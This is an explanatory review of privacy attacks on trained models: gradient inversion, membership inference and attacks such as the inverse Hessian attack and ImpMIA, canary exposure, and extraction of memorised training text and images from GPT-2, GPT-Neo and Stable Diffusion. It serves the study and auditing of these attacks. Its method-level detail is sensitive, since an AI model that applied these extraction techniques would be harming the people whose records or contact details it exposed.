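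The server in these experiments follows the rules. This weakens the conclusion of the review *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024) that gradient inversion poses only a limited threat to language models. But the client in *TIGER* shares the gradient of a batch, which gives the attacker much cleaner information than an update that combines hundreds of steps.

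### Dishonest servers and secure aggregation

A server that breaks the rules can do far more, because it chooses the parameters that participants use. Geiping and colleagues point out that it could put a fully connected layer at the start of the network, or set the early layers to pass the image through unchanged. Du and colleagues describe other attacks that adjust the first layer so that each neuron responds to only one record in the batch. Each neuron's mixture then contains a single record, which the division recovers exactly. *Learning to Invert* (2022) notes that carefully chosen parameters allow exact recovery even from large batches.

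Researchers disagree about whether a dishonest server is a realistic threat. Du and colleagues consider the assumption excessive, because participants can easily detect odd layers or large-scale changes to the parameters. Shi, Kotevska and colleagues (2024), in *Dealing Doubt*, call malicious servers and participants realistic and far more dangerous to privacy than those that only observe. A hospital that runs whatever model it receives without checking it will not notice such changes. Some manipulations are also subtle. Geiping and colleagues improved their reconstructions by swapping two classes in the last layer, which makes the model wrong about an image it had learned and so enlarges that image's gradient. They judged the swap hard for a participant to detect.

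With *secure aggregation*, participants encrypt their updates so that the server can decrypt only the sum. A passive server then sees roughly what a participant sees, so its attack accuracy in the DenseNet experiment would be closer to 72% than 79%. The sum still carries information, since Melis and colleagues detected people's photos from combined updates.

Secure aggregation makes gradient inversion harder in the same way as a larger batch does. If each hospital takes one step from the same parameters, the sum of their gradients is the gradient of one large batch containing all their records. A 2023 attack described by Bouros and Liavas separates the mixed gradients statistically, much as one might separate voices in recordings of several people talking at once. A dishonest server may also get around secure aggregation if it chooses parameters that let it attack large batches.

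### How realistic the successful attacks are

Du and colleagues tested gradient inversion under more ordinary conditions and called it "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". Most demonstrations assume that a participant puts all its data in one batch and takes one step. Participants usually take many steps in practice, and Du and colleagues proved that reconstruction becomes much harder as the number of steps grows. Geiping and colleagues had found that even 100 local steps made no difference, but their participant started with an untrained network and used the same single image at every step, whereas a hospital with thousands of patients uses different records at each step.

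Du and colleagues also found that inversion works only early in training. Geiping and colleagues did invert gradients from trained networks, at least for single images, but the general pattern is the opposite of what Nasr and colleagues found for membership inference, which worked best in late rounds. Membership inference relies on what the model has retained, while inversion needs only a gradient that depends strongly on the record, so an update can expose a patient whom the finished model would not.

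The strongest doubts about these attacks come from Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. They attacked five modern image classifiers at full resolution, with one image per update and known labels. Only Swin-T leaked recognizable structure, and adding a second image to the batch reduced its reconstruction almost entirely to noise. Small design choices mattered a great deal. The attack recovered recognizable images from batches of 16 when an 18-layer ResNet rescaled its signals before each convolution, but nothing meaningful when it rescaled them afterwards.

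Valadi and colleagues tested each setting on a single target image, chosen because it was easy to attack. They also excluded attacks that use knowledge learned from other images. One such attack, GradViT, used a second, pretrained network to reconstruct full-resolution photographs in 2022. *Learning to Invert* argues that plain gradient matching underestimates an attacker with similar data, who can train a separate model to turn gradients back into records.

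These doubts matter to hospitals. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot project in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The national privacy authority concluded that the shared parameters might contain sensitive information that an attacker could reconstruct, and the project was not extended. Its models used tables of patient data rather than images, and Valadi and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to tables. They also warn that common medical-imaging models resemble the ones they found vulnerable. There is reason for caution with tables, because the hospital model that Nasr and colleagues attacked consisted entirely of fully connected layers. A server that received the gradient of one patient's record from such a model could recover the record by division, though recovering records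 from an update built from hundreds of batches would be much harder.

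## Does access to the parameters help? 2019 to 2026

Participants in federated learning receive the model's parameters automatically, but a hospital with a finished model can choose whether to publish them or only answer queries. Nasr and colleagues found that gradients made membership inference more accurate, but they compared against a weak black-box attack. Sablayrolles and colleagues argued in 2019 that the best possible attack needs only the model's loss, so publishing the parameters would not expose anyone further. Suri and colleagues replied in 2024 that the argument assumes a kind of training that differs from common practice.

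### Why the loss could be enough

Suppose an insurer knows all the hospital's training records except possibly Anna's. It also has the trained parameters, θ, and asks whether they are more probable if the hospital trained with her record or without it. The argument has five steps:

1. By Bayes' rule, the odds that Anna is a member are the odds before seeing the model, multiplied by P(θ | trained with Anna) / P(θ | trained without Anna).
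2. Assume that training produces parameters θ with a probability proportional to e^(−total training loss/T), where T sets how random the training is. Parameters with the same total loss are then equally probable.
3. Anna's record adds her loss, ℓ(θ), to the total, which multiplies the probability by e^(−ℓ(θ)/T). The other records contribute the same factor with or without her, so it cancels.
4. Each distribution also has a constant that makes its probabilities add up to 1. The ratio of the two constants depends on how well models trained without Anna predict her record, but not on θ.
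5. Taking logarithms leaves

log of the ratio = (τ − ℓ(θ))/T, where τ = −T · log(average of e^(−ℓ/T) over models trained without Anna).

The threshold τ is roughly the typical loss on Anna's record for models that weren't trained on it. The parameters matter only through the loss ℓ(θ), which a black-box attacker can compute from the output probabilities. An attacker who doesn't know the other records averages the answer over what those records could be.

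For example, suppose T = 1 and three models trained without Anna have losses of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 on her record. Then τ is 1.42. If the hospital's model has a loss of 0.5, the log ratio is 0.92, and an attacker who started at even odds should assign a 71% probability to her being a member. Boris's record is easier to predict, and models trained without him have losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. For him τ is 0.30, so the same loss of 0.5 gives a probability of only 45%. Long and colleagues had already judged each record against models trained without it, and the derivation explains why this comparison works.

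### The attacks of 2019

Nobody can average over every model the hospital might have trained, so Sablayrolles and colleagues used approximations. One attack applies a single threshold to all records, and another estimates a threshold for each record from 30 reference models. In a balanced test on a small CIFAR-10 network, the single threshold was right 77.1% of the time and the individual thresholds 77.6%, compared with 73.9% for Shokri and colleagues' attack. The individual thresholds helped little because they were nearly the same for most images.

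On large ImageNet classifiers trained without data augmentation, the single threshold identified membership correctly about 90% of the time, compared with about 77% for the simple rule of answering "member" whenever the classifier's prediction is correct. With strong random cropping and mirroring, the threshold's accuracy fell to between 64% and 68%, at most 3 points above the simple rule.

The same paper includes an attack that does use the parameters. The attacker trains a comparison model, with parameters θ₀, on separate data and computes

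score = −(θ − θ₀) · (gradient of the loss on Anna's record at θ₀).

Training on Anna's record moves the parameters in the direction that lowers her loss, and the score measures how far the hospital's parameters lie in that direction. On a logistic regression that distinguished trucks from boats, this attack was right 57.0% of the time with the smallest dataset, compared with 54.4% for the single loss threshold. With the largest dataset, the figures were 51.8% and 51.0%. This is consistent with the theory that the loss is enough when the attacker has the right threshold for each record, because the comparison model supplies some of the information needed to set that threshold.

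For a two-class logistic regression, this score is almost the same as Leino and Fredrikson's. It equals their z, which compares the target's weights with the proxy's, multiplied by one minus the probability the proxy assigns to the correct class. Sablayrolles and colleagues could not apply their version to deep networks because of mismatched neurons, a problem that Leino and Fredrikson's attack was designed to avoid.

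### What ordinary training does differently

Suri and colleagues object to the second step of the derivation. One training method produces roughly the assumed distribution, but it adds carefully scaled random noise to every update and shrinks the updates towards zero. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent makes larger updates, stops after a limited number of them, and gets its randomness from which records fall into each batch.

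The difference matters because a network's loss rises steeply in some directions away from its minimum and hardly at all in others. Under the 2019 assumption, the parameters spread further in the flat directions. But batch noise is weak in the flat directions and strong in the steep ones. With small steps, the parameters therefore spread about equally in all directions, and their probability depends mainly on their distance from the minimum. Two sets of parameters with the same total loss can then have different probabilities, so the cancellation in step 3 no longer leaves only Anna's loss.

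The attacker now has to estimate how far Anna's record moves the minimum. The gradient for her record measures how strongly it pulls on each parameter, but the same pull moves the minimum much further in a direction where the loss curves gently than in one where it curves sharply. The *Hessian*, a matrix with an entry for every pair of parameters, describes this curvature. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian gives an estimate of the shift.

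### The Inverse Hessian Attack

Suri and colleagues derived the best score under their description of training. Leaving out two terms that come from a penalty on large parameters and made almost no difference in their tests, it is

score = ℓ/(1 + μ) − (1/λ)·(|u|²/n + 2u·v).

Here u is the inverse Hessian times the gradient on Anna's record, and v is the inverse Hessian times the average gradient on the other training records. There are n training records, λ is the step size, and μ is the momentum, the share of each step that carries over into the next.

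The second bracket equals n times the squared distance from the parameters to the minimum with Anna, minus n times the squared distance to the minimum without her. Suppose one parameter's minimum is 3.00 without her and 3.02 with her, and training ended at 3.015. The final value is closer to 3.02, which is slight evidence that she is a member. Random batches could easily have left one parameter there even if she were not a member, but the evidence adds up over thousands of parameters, as it did over thousands of sites in the DNA test.

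The derivation assumes that the loss is quadratic near the minimum, that training has settled there, and that removing one record changes neither the lowest loss nor the curvature. Suri and colleagues expect the last assumption to hold for typical records but not for outliers, which are often the most exposed to attack.

They tested the attack on small models because the size of the Hessian grows with the square of the number of parameters. Their shopping classifier had 32 hidden neurons and about 22,500 parameters, so its Hessian had about 500 million entries. The clothing classifier had six hidden neurons, and a logistic regression sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. They mainly compared the attack with LiRA, a 2022 attack that compares the target's loss on a record with the losses of reference models trained with and without that record.

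| Model | AUC, loss alone | AUC, LiRA | AUC, inverse Hessian | TPR at 0.1% FPR, LiRA | TPR at 0.1% FPR, inverse Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 0.531 | 0.644 | 0.703 | 0.98% | 7.52% |
| Digits | 0.500 | 0.568 | 0.542 | 0.63% | 0.51% |
| Clothing | 0.507 | 0.578 | 0.594 | 0.63% | 0.89% |

The new attack identified over seven times as many members as LiRA on the shopping data at the strict cutoff, and performed about as well as LiRA on the images. It also needs no reference models. Testing 1,000 records took about one hour, compared with three for LiRA.

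The inverse Hessian attack requires the attacker to know all the other training records, which LiRA does not. To check whether this knowledge explained the result, Suri and colleagues gave it to two black-box attacks on a model trained on less shopping data. For each record, these attacks used reference models trained on all the other members. They reached AUCs of 0.737 and 0.633, compared with 0.791 for the inverse Hessian attack. This suggests that access to the parameters helped, but the evidence is incomplete. Ordinary LiRA reached 0.767 without the extra knowledge, so the two black-box attacks evidently made poor use of it.

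The advantage shrinks quickly when the attacker knows fewer of the other records. On the same model, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was 19.1% when the attacker knew all of them, 4.2% with 90% and 1.6% with 80%, compared with 2.8% for LiRA. An insurer that knows 80% of the hospital's patients would therefore do better with LiRA, if it could train suitable reference models.

The attack also performed poorly on larger networks. On a four-layer network, its AUC was 0.691, compared with 0.843 for LiRA. Changing a constant that stabilizes the inversion of the Hessian raised the attack's AUC to 0.768, but auditors have no established way to choose this constant in advance.

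The two attacks also often identify different members. At an FPR of about 30%, each identified roughly 65% of the members in a sample, but they classified only 44% of those members the same way. Two independent attacks with the same success rates would agree on about 54%. A hospital that tests its model with LiRA alone could therefore miss patients whom an attack using the parameters would identify.

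### Self-influence

*Membership Inference Attack Using Self Influence Functions* (Cohen and Giryes, 2024) also uses the gradient and the Hessian, but doesn't require the other training records. Its score is g·H⁻¹g, where g is the gradient on the record and H is the Hessian. The score estimates how much training on a record changes the model's loss on that record. Members' scores tend to cluster near zero, so the attack labels a record a member if its score falls within a certain range and the model classifies it correctly. The attacker needs some known members and non-members to set the range.

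In later tests, the score added little. Suri and colleagues computed it with the exact Hessian and got the same AUCs as with the loss alone on all three of their models. *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) tested an adapted version on a larger CIFAR-10 network. The AUC was 0.62, but at an FPR of 0.01% the TPR was also 0.01%, no better than guessing. Both groups ranked records by the score and left out the original attack's range learned from known members, so these results are stronger evidence about the score than about the complete method.

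### Parameters as a sum of gradients

Golbari and colleagues start from a different theory, in which a trained network's parameters are approximately a weighted sum of gradients from its training records. The reason is easiest to see when training includes *weight decay*, a penalty on large parameters. The hospital then minimizes

(sum of the losses on the training records) + (c/2)·|θ|²,

where c sets the strength of the penalty. At a minimum the gradient of this expression is zero, so

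(sum of the gradients on the training records) + c·θ = 0, which gives θ = −(1/c)·(sum of the gradients on the training records).

Theorists proved in 2019 and 2020 that once certain networks trained without weight decay classify every training record correctly, further training brings their parameters closer to the direction of a weighted sum of gradients. Only members, the records used in training, contribute to this sum. Each gradient is taken of a record's *margin*, the model's score for the right class minus its highest score for any other class. In theory, only the records with the smallest margin have weights above zero, so the parameters depend most on the records closest to the boundary between classes.

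Haim, Vardi and colleagues (2022) used this to reconstruct images in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*. They treated the images and their weights as unknowns and adjusted them until the weighted sum matched the parameters. According to Golbari and colleagues, the method recovered dozens of nearly pixel-perfect training images from two-class classifiers, and later work extended it to more classes. The method resembles gradient inversion but needs only the finished model. So far it has worked only on simple networks trained on at most a few thousand examples.

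Membership inference is an easier problem because the attacker already has the candidate records and needs only their weights. ImpMIA works as follows:

1. Collect a pool of candidates that includes most of the training set, and discard those the model misclassifies.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin for each remaining candidate.
3. Find the weights for which the sum of these gradients comes closest to the direction of the model's parameters, working on blocks of about 150,000 parameters at a time.
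4. Combine each candidate's weights across the blocks, and treat the highest scores as the likeliest members.

A modern network has far more parameters than the pool has candidates, so the attacker has many more equations than unknowns. The attacker needs no reference models, known members or information about how the hospital trained the model.

Golbari and colleagues compared the attack with LiRA on 18-layer ResNets trained on 25,000 images each. In the condition favourable to LiRA, its 256 reference models used the target's training settings, half the candidates were members, and the non-members came from the same dataset. In the unfavourable condition, the reference models used different training settings from the target's, fewer than a third of the candidates were members, and most non-members came from other datasets.

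| TPR at 0.01% FPR | LiRA, favourable | ImpMIA, favourable | LiRA, unfavourable | ImpMIA, unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.28% | 1.48% | 0.55% | 2.76% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.26% | 9.66% | 7.90% | 14.86% |
| CINIC-10 | 7.59% | 3.67% | 2.27% | 5.32% |

LiRA found two to four times as many members as ImpMIA when the attacker could imitate the target model's training, and ImpMIA found two to five times as many as LiRA when the attacker couldn't. When only the training settings were wrong, LiRA still found more members on all three datasets. When the only problem was that the pool included images from other datasets, the two attacks were about equal. ImpMIA's clear lead therefore depends on LiRA facing several problems at once.

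The unfavourable setting is also easier in one respect. Of its 55,000 non-members, 50,000 came from other datasets, so an attack can reject many of them because they look unlike the training images. This probably helps explain why ImpMIA did better there than in the favourable setting. The favourable setting gives cleaner evidence that the parameters reveal members, and ImpMIA's true positive rate there, 1.48%, was 148 times its false positive rate.

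The attack also becomes weaker if the pool omits much of the training set. On CIFAR-10, its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was 6.8% when the pool contained every member. When the pool contained a tenth of them, the TPR was 3.0%, about the same as LiRA's. The attack suits someone who suspects that a model was trained on part of a public dataset. The insurer could not use it well because it has only a few patients' records.

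### Attention and drift in language models

Researchers reported much higher success with white-box attacks on language models in 2026. *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) uses *attention*, the mechanism that sets how much each word in a text draws on the others. Each layer of a language model contains many attention *heads*, and each head gives every word a set of weights over the words it can draw on. The attack measures how these weights change from one layer to the next, and how they change when the attacker drops words, replaces them or puts unrelated text in front. A small neural network then learns from labelled examples to tell members from non-members.

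On WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia passages, the attack reached an AUC of 0.996 against a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, compared with 0.676 for an attack based on the loss. But WikiMIA's members are older than its non-members, and a classifier trained on labelled examples can learn to recognize a passage's period. Attention weights depend on what a passage contains as well as on what the model memorized.

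The second benchmark, MIMIR, draws on the text used to train the Pythia models. On a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the attack's AUC was 1.0 for computer code and 0.71 for web pages. Loss alone scored 0.88 on the code, which suggests that the members and non-members there also differ in other ways. It scored only 0.54 on the web pages, so the attack's 0.71 looks like a real improvement. At an FPR of 1%, however, the attack found just 6.3% of the members, compared with 5.6% for loss alone.

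One way to check whether the classifier detects membership would be to repeat the attack on a model trained on none of the texts. If the classifier still separated the two groups, it would be responding to differences between the texts. Zaree and colleagues report no such test. They also explain the signal inconsistently, describing members' attention as more sensitive to altered text in one passage and more stable in another. The classifier would work in either case, so its success does not show which explanation is right.

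*G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the model slightly worse at a question and measures how the model changes. The attacker takes one training step in reverse, which raises the loss on the right answer, much as Nasr and colleagues' active attacker did in federated learning. Before and after the step, the attacker records the loss, the model's score for the answer and one measurement of its internal state. The attacker also records how far the internal state moved. A logistic regression trained on labelled examples turns these seven numbers into a probability of membership. Across three models and three sets of questions, the AUC ranged from 0.90 to nearly 1.

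The members were questions and answers on which Ranjan and colleagues had fine-tuned the models to make them memorize the facts. The non-members were either questions about events after the model's original training or questions with wrong answers. The paper says both groups come from the same distribution, but a model can often distinguish a right answer from a wrong one without having trained on that question, so the classifier may be separating true statements from false ones, or old facts from new. Fine-tuning on a random half of the correct question-and-answer pairs and using the other half as non-members would have avoided this.

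The reverse step also contributed little. Removing the measurements taken after it lowered the AUC on one Llama model only from 0.960 to 0.950, so most of what separated the groups was already present in the unaltered model.

### When the parameters add something

The more reliable evidence comes from models trained on images or shopping records, where at least some tests drew members and non-members at random from the same data. In these settings, how much the parameters help depends on what else the attacker has. An attacker who has similar data and can imitate the target model's training usually does better using the loss and reference models than using the white-box attacks tested so far. Parameters are more useful to an attacker who has most of the training records but cannot train good reference models.

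A hospital checking its own model fits this description well, because it knows every record and may not want to hold any back for reference models. It can use the inverse Hessian attack if the model is small enough. An outsider is in a similar position when the training data came from a public collection. The insurer has only Anna's record and doesn't know the other training records. If the parameters are published, it can still use Leino and Fredrikson's attack, provided it can find similar patients.

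We don't know how much an ideal attacker would gain from access to the parameters. Suri and colleagues showed that, under their assumptions, the best membership inference attack uses the parameters, but they did not show how far the best black-box attack falls short of it. The parameters matter more for reconstruction. Haim and colleagues' method matches candidate images against the parameters, so an attacker who sees only the loss on records they already have cannot use this method.

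## Extraction from generative models, 2018 to 2023

An attacker can often extract training data without access to the model's parameters or a record to test. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers extracted secrets they had planted in training data, photographs, and training text from OpenAI's GPT-2 and ChatGPT. They also measured what makes a passage easy to extract, and found that repetition in the training data is a major factor.

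### Planting a secret

A language model processes text as *tokens*, usually words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of a passage's tokens gives the probability of the passage. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) asked whether a model memorizes rare details that don't help it predict other text, such as someone's credit card number. A high probability alone doesn't prove memorization, because models also assign high probabilities to common phrases.

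They therefore planted a *canary*, an artificial record with a random part, such as the sentence "The random number is 281265017". Nothing else in the training data favours this number over any other, so a model that strongly prefers it must have memorized it. Sorting all possible numbers by the probability the model gives them yields the canary's rank, and

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret).

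There are a billion nine-digit numbers, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. A canary at rank 1 therefore has an exposure of 29.9 bits, and one at rank 1,000 has 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9 bits. An attacker without the model would need about half a billion guesses on average, while one who tries the numbers in the model's order needs 1,000 guesses to reach a canary at rank 1,000. Each further bit of exposure halves the number of guesses. Half of all canaries the model never trained on would have an exposure below 1 bit.

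In a small model trained on 5 megabytes of financial news, the canary ranked first, and the next candidates differed from it only slightly. Carlini and colleagues extracted it without scoring all billion candidates. They built the number digit by digit, always extending the partial number to which the model assigned the highest probability, which took about 100,000 queries. They usually estimated exposure by fitting a curve to the scores of a sample of candidates, so an estimate can exceed 29.9, the highest exact value possible with a billion candidates. Extraction always worked when the estimate was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

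The amount of other training data strongly affected memorization. A translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorized a canary inserted four times. Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that suggests how to finish a sentence, learns from billions of word sequences in users' emails. Even after 10,000 insertions into its training data, a canary reached an exposure of only about 10. The model assigned it roughly 1,000 times the probability of a random alternative, but an attacker could not have extracted it.

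Carlini and colleagues also looked for real secrets in emails that a US regulator had published from Enron, a bankrupt energy company. They chose several employees who had sent credit card or social security numbers and trained a separate model on each one's emails. They extracted three of ten such numbers within hours. The result shows that natural secrets are at risk as well as planted ones. However, each model was trained on at most 5.6 megabytes of text, so the result does not show how often a large model would reveal such secrets.

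### Memorization before overfitting

The financial-news model began to memorize the canary early in training. After one pass through the training data, it assigned the canary about eight times the probability of a random alternative, and after three passes the canary's exposure was 8. In another run, the loss on new text was lowest after ten passes and then rose, and exposure reached its maximum at the same point.

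Standard remedies for overfitting left exposure unchanged. This was true of weight decay, even though it improved predictions on new text, and of storing each parameter with a quarter as many bits.

Carlini and colleagues looked at overtraining, the stage at which the loss on new text starts to rise. Their experiment shows that a developer who stops training at the best moment for accuracy may also stop when the secret is most exposed. It doesn't show memorization without any generalization gap, because a gap between training loss and test loss can open well before overtraining begins.

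### How the design of a canary affects the result

Canaries are still a common way to audit models, but a study by OpenAI researchers shows that audit results can depend heavily on the canaries' design. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to classify questions from bank customers. They added 64 canaries, each with an invented customer and a four-digit code that the model had to include in its answer. There are 10,000 possible codes, so the maximum exposure is 13.3.

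When the question did not contain the code, the median canary reached that maximum by 16 repetitions. When the question contained it, median exposure, measured with the code hidden, was still below 1.2 after 64 repetitions. The model had learned to copy the code from the question without associating it with the customer. When the researchers put a different code in the question, the model copied the new one every time.

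If the hospital fine-tunes a model to turn doctors' notes into discharge letters, this result implies that a diagnosis that appears only in the letter is at more risk than one that also appears in the notes, because the model has to memorize a diagnosis it can't copy from the notes.

Exposure also depended on when the canaries appeared during training. With a constant step size, canaries that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 3.7 if they came early and 13.3 if they came late. When the step size shrank during training, as it often does in practice, the order reversed, with medians of 8.8 for early canaries and 1.3 for late ones. The frequency of other canaries also affected exposure. Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when all the others did too, but reached the maximum when some of the others appeared more often. A low exposure in one test is therefore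 weak evidence that real records are safe.

### Text from GPT-2

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, attacked a model they had not trained, without having its training data. OpenAI had trained GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages. Its loss on that text was only about 10% lower than on new text, and many people assumed that a model with so small a gap would not leak. The attack had four steps:

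1. Generate 600,000 passages of 256 tokens each. A third started from nothing, a third started with extra randomness in the first 20 tokens, and a third continued a few words taken from web pages.
2. Score the passages with six different membership signals.
3. For each of the 18 combinations of starting method and signal, pick 100 high-scoring passages, leaving out near-duplicates.
4. Search the web for these 1,800 passages, and ask OpenAI to check them against the training data.

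The simplest signal that GPT-2 has memorized a passage is the probability it assigns to that passage. This works poorly because GPT-2 also assigns high probability to text that repeats a phrase many times. Better signals compare GPT-2 with something that also handles repetition well but has memorized less, such as a smaller version of GPT-2 or the file compressor zlib. If GPT-2 assigns very high probability to a passage that zlib can hardly shorten, GPT-2 has probably memorized it. The smaller model or zlib serves the same purpose as a reference model in membership inference.

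| Memorized passages per 100 checked | Started from nothing | Extra randomness | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's probability alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Compared with the smallest GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Compared with zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |

Of the 1,800 passages, 604 were memorized. Many were harmless, such as news, licences and error logs. But 46 passages that weren't news named people, and 16 gave private individuals' contact details. One contained a person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. Carlini and colleagues recovered a 1,450-line file of computer code by prompting the model to continue from another passage. Some of the memorized text was no longer on the web pages it came from.

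One passage included a long random identifier that occurs in only one training document. Nobody could guess such a string, so it is very strong evidence of memorization. However, a string can occur many times in one document. Carlini and colleagues list nine random strings that each appear in a single document, between 10 and 311 times.

The 604 passages are about 0.1% of those generated, a lower bound because the team checked only 1,800. As in Long and colleagues' classifiers, a few records had an unusually low loss even though the average gap was small.

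### Model size, repetition and prompt length

One page in GPT-2's training data listed links to Reddit discussions, some of them many times. When prompted with the beginning that these links shared, the full-sized model reproduced every tested link that occurred at least 33 times, while the smallest version, with about a twelfth as many parameters, reproduced none of the tested links.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, studied such effects systematically in GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on a public text collection called the Pile. They gave a model all but the last 50 tokens of a training passage, and counted the passage as extractable if the model completed it exactly, choosing the likeliest token each time. Fifty tokens are about 25 words. Three factors mattered:

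- **Model size.** A tenfold increase in parameters raised the extractable share by 19 percentage points.
- **Repetition.** The share grew roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data.
- **Prompt length.** The largest model, with six billion parameters, completed 33% of passages from 50 tokens of preceding text and 65% from 450.

Some passages, such as lists of consecutive numbers, are easy to complete without memorization. To allow for this, Carlini and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-2, which was trained on different data. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

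These percentages come from a sample chosen to include many heavily repeated passages. In a random sample of 1,000-token passages, the largest GPT-Neo model completed 7%, the smallest 4% and GPT-2 2%. Size therefore had much less effect on typical text, even though the largest model had 48 times as many parameters as the smallest. Carlini and colleagues estimated that at least 1% of the Pile was extractable from the largest model.

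Memorization is hard to detect from outside because a model may reveal memorized text only when given a long prompt. An insurer who knows only Anna's name may get nothing from the hospital's letter-writing model, while someone with the first page of her letter may get the second. The hospital, unlike the insurer, has the whole letter, so it can prompt the model with the first page and check whether the output matches the second.

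Memorization also varied widely between model families. Of passages repeated 100 times, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters memorized 54%, but a similarly sized T5 model, which learns by filling in gaps in a text, memorized only 3.5%. The OPT models, trained on a modified and deduplicated version of the Pile, memorized far less of the Pile than GPT-Neo did. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether data cleaning or the other changes to the data explained the difference.

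### Removing duplicates

If repetition makes text extractable, a developer can remove the repeats. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found many repeats in standard datasets. In C4, a large collection of web pages, one 61-word sentence from a text about wedding designs occurred 61,036 times, although C4's creators had already removed some duplicates. Many repeats were pages generated from a template, with only a place name or a date changed.

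Lee and colleagues used two methods to find duplicate text. The first finds identical strings of at least 50 tokens and cuts the extra copies. It does this by alphabetically sorting every suffix of the dataset (the text from a given position to the end), which places passages that start the same way next to each other. The second looks for whole documents that share most of their five-token sequences, so it also catches pages that differ in a few words.

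They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original and the cleaned data, and had them generate text without a prompt. After one pass through the data, 1.9% of the original model's output belonged to passages of 50 or more tokens copied from the training data. The share was 0.14% for the model trained on data cleaned with the first method and 0.19% for the second. The cleaned data was up to 19% smaller, but the models trained on it predicted new text about as well or better.

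Developers quickly adopted deduplication of training data. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) reported that, of the larger language models known at the time, all but GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 either used some form of deduplication or had training data described too vaguely to tell.

Deduplication reduces copying but does not prevent all of it. Carlini and colleagues tested the models that Lee and colleagues had trained and found that removing exact repeats cut the memorized share from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data. It made no difference for passages that occurred more than about 100 times, probably because some variants survived deduplication. Lee and colleagues warn that removing duplicates is not enough to protect passwords or medical records, which should not be in the training data at all.

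The hospital may create the danger itself if its doctors paste the same summary of Anna's history into each new letter, because a detail about her could then occur dozens of times.

### Photographs from image generators

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion are *diffusion models*, which learn to remove noise. During training, the program mixes an image with random noise,

noisy image = √a · image + √(1 − a) · noise,

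where a lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the image remains. The model predicts the noise, and its loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the real noise. To create a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a text prompt.

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) tested Stable Diffusion for memorization using the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in its training data. It generated 500 images from each caption, 175 million in total. Different starting noise should produce different images, so if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, the paper treated them as a suspected memorized image and compared them with the original.

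The researchers found 94 copies by measuring the distance between pixels, and reported a total of 109 after inspecting the most likely candidates by eye. (They say they added 13 by eye, which would make 107.) Most of the copies showed a recognizable person. The yield was tiny for 175 million pictures, and the search concentrated on duplicated images, most of which had at least 100 near-copies in the training data.

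Google's Imagen, a larger model than Stable Diffusion trained on fewer images, copied more of its training data. Nasr and colleagues extracted 23 images by prompting Imagen with the captions of its 1,000 most duplicated training images. They also extracted three of the 500 training images least like any others. Each of the three occurred only once in the training data, so extraction does not always require repetition. They found none when they tried the same approach on 10,000 unusual images from Stable Diffusion's training data.

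In experiments on CIFAR-10, the team recovered 1,280 training images from about a million generated ones. After they removed 5,275 near-duplicates from the training data and retrained, the number fell to 986, a much smaller improvement than Lee and colleagues had achieved with text. Diffusion models also copied more than *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), an older kind of image model whose generator never receives the training images directly. In a test of public models, two diffusion models reproduced 301 and 232 training images, while five GANs reproduced between 49 and 150.

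An attacker who already has part of an image can do better. Nasr and colleagues hid the left half of 100 images and had models fill in each one 5,000 times, keeping the versions that looked most like training data. These versions were closer to the original when the model had trained on the image. This difference counts as a leak of information about the training images under Yeom and colleagues' standard for attribute inference.

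### Image models in 2025 and 2026

Image generators still copy training images, and recent research focuses on explaining and preventing this. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) gives a theoretical account of the process, supported by experiments. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) traces it to the list of numbers that a separate network, CLIP, produces to represent the prompt. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes strengthening the link between text and image.

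According to *Unconsciously Forget* (2025), existing methods can largely prevent copying by changing the prompt's representation or how the prompt guides the image. The method in *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) also works during image generation, because most developers start from a model someone else trained and cannot change the original training.

Such fixes suit a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but they do little for a published model, because an attacker with the parameters can run the model without them. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) makes this point about models that people fine-tune on small collections of images and share online, and presents an attack that extracts those images.

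### Text from ChatGPT

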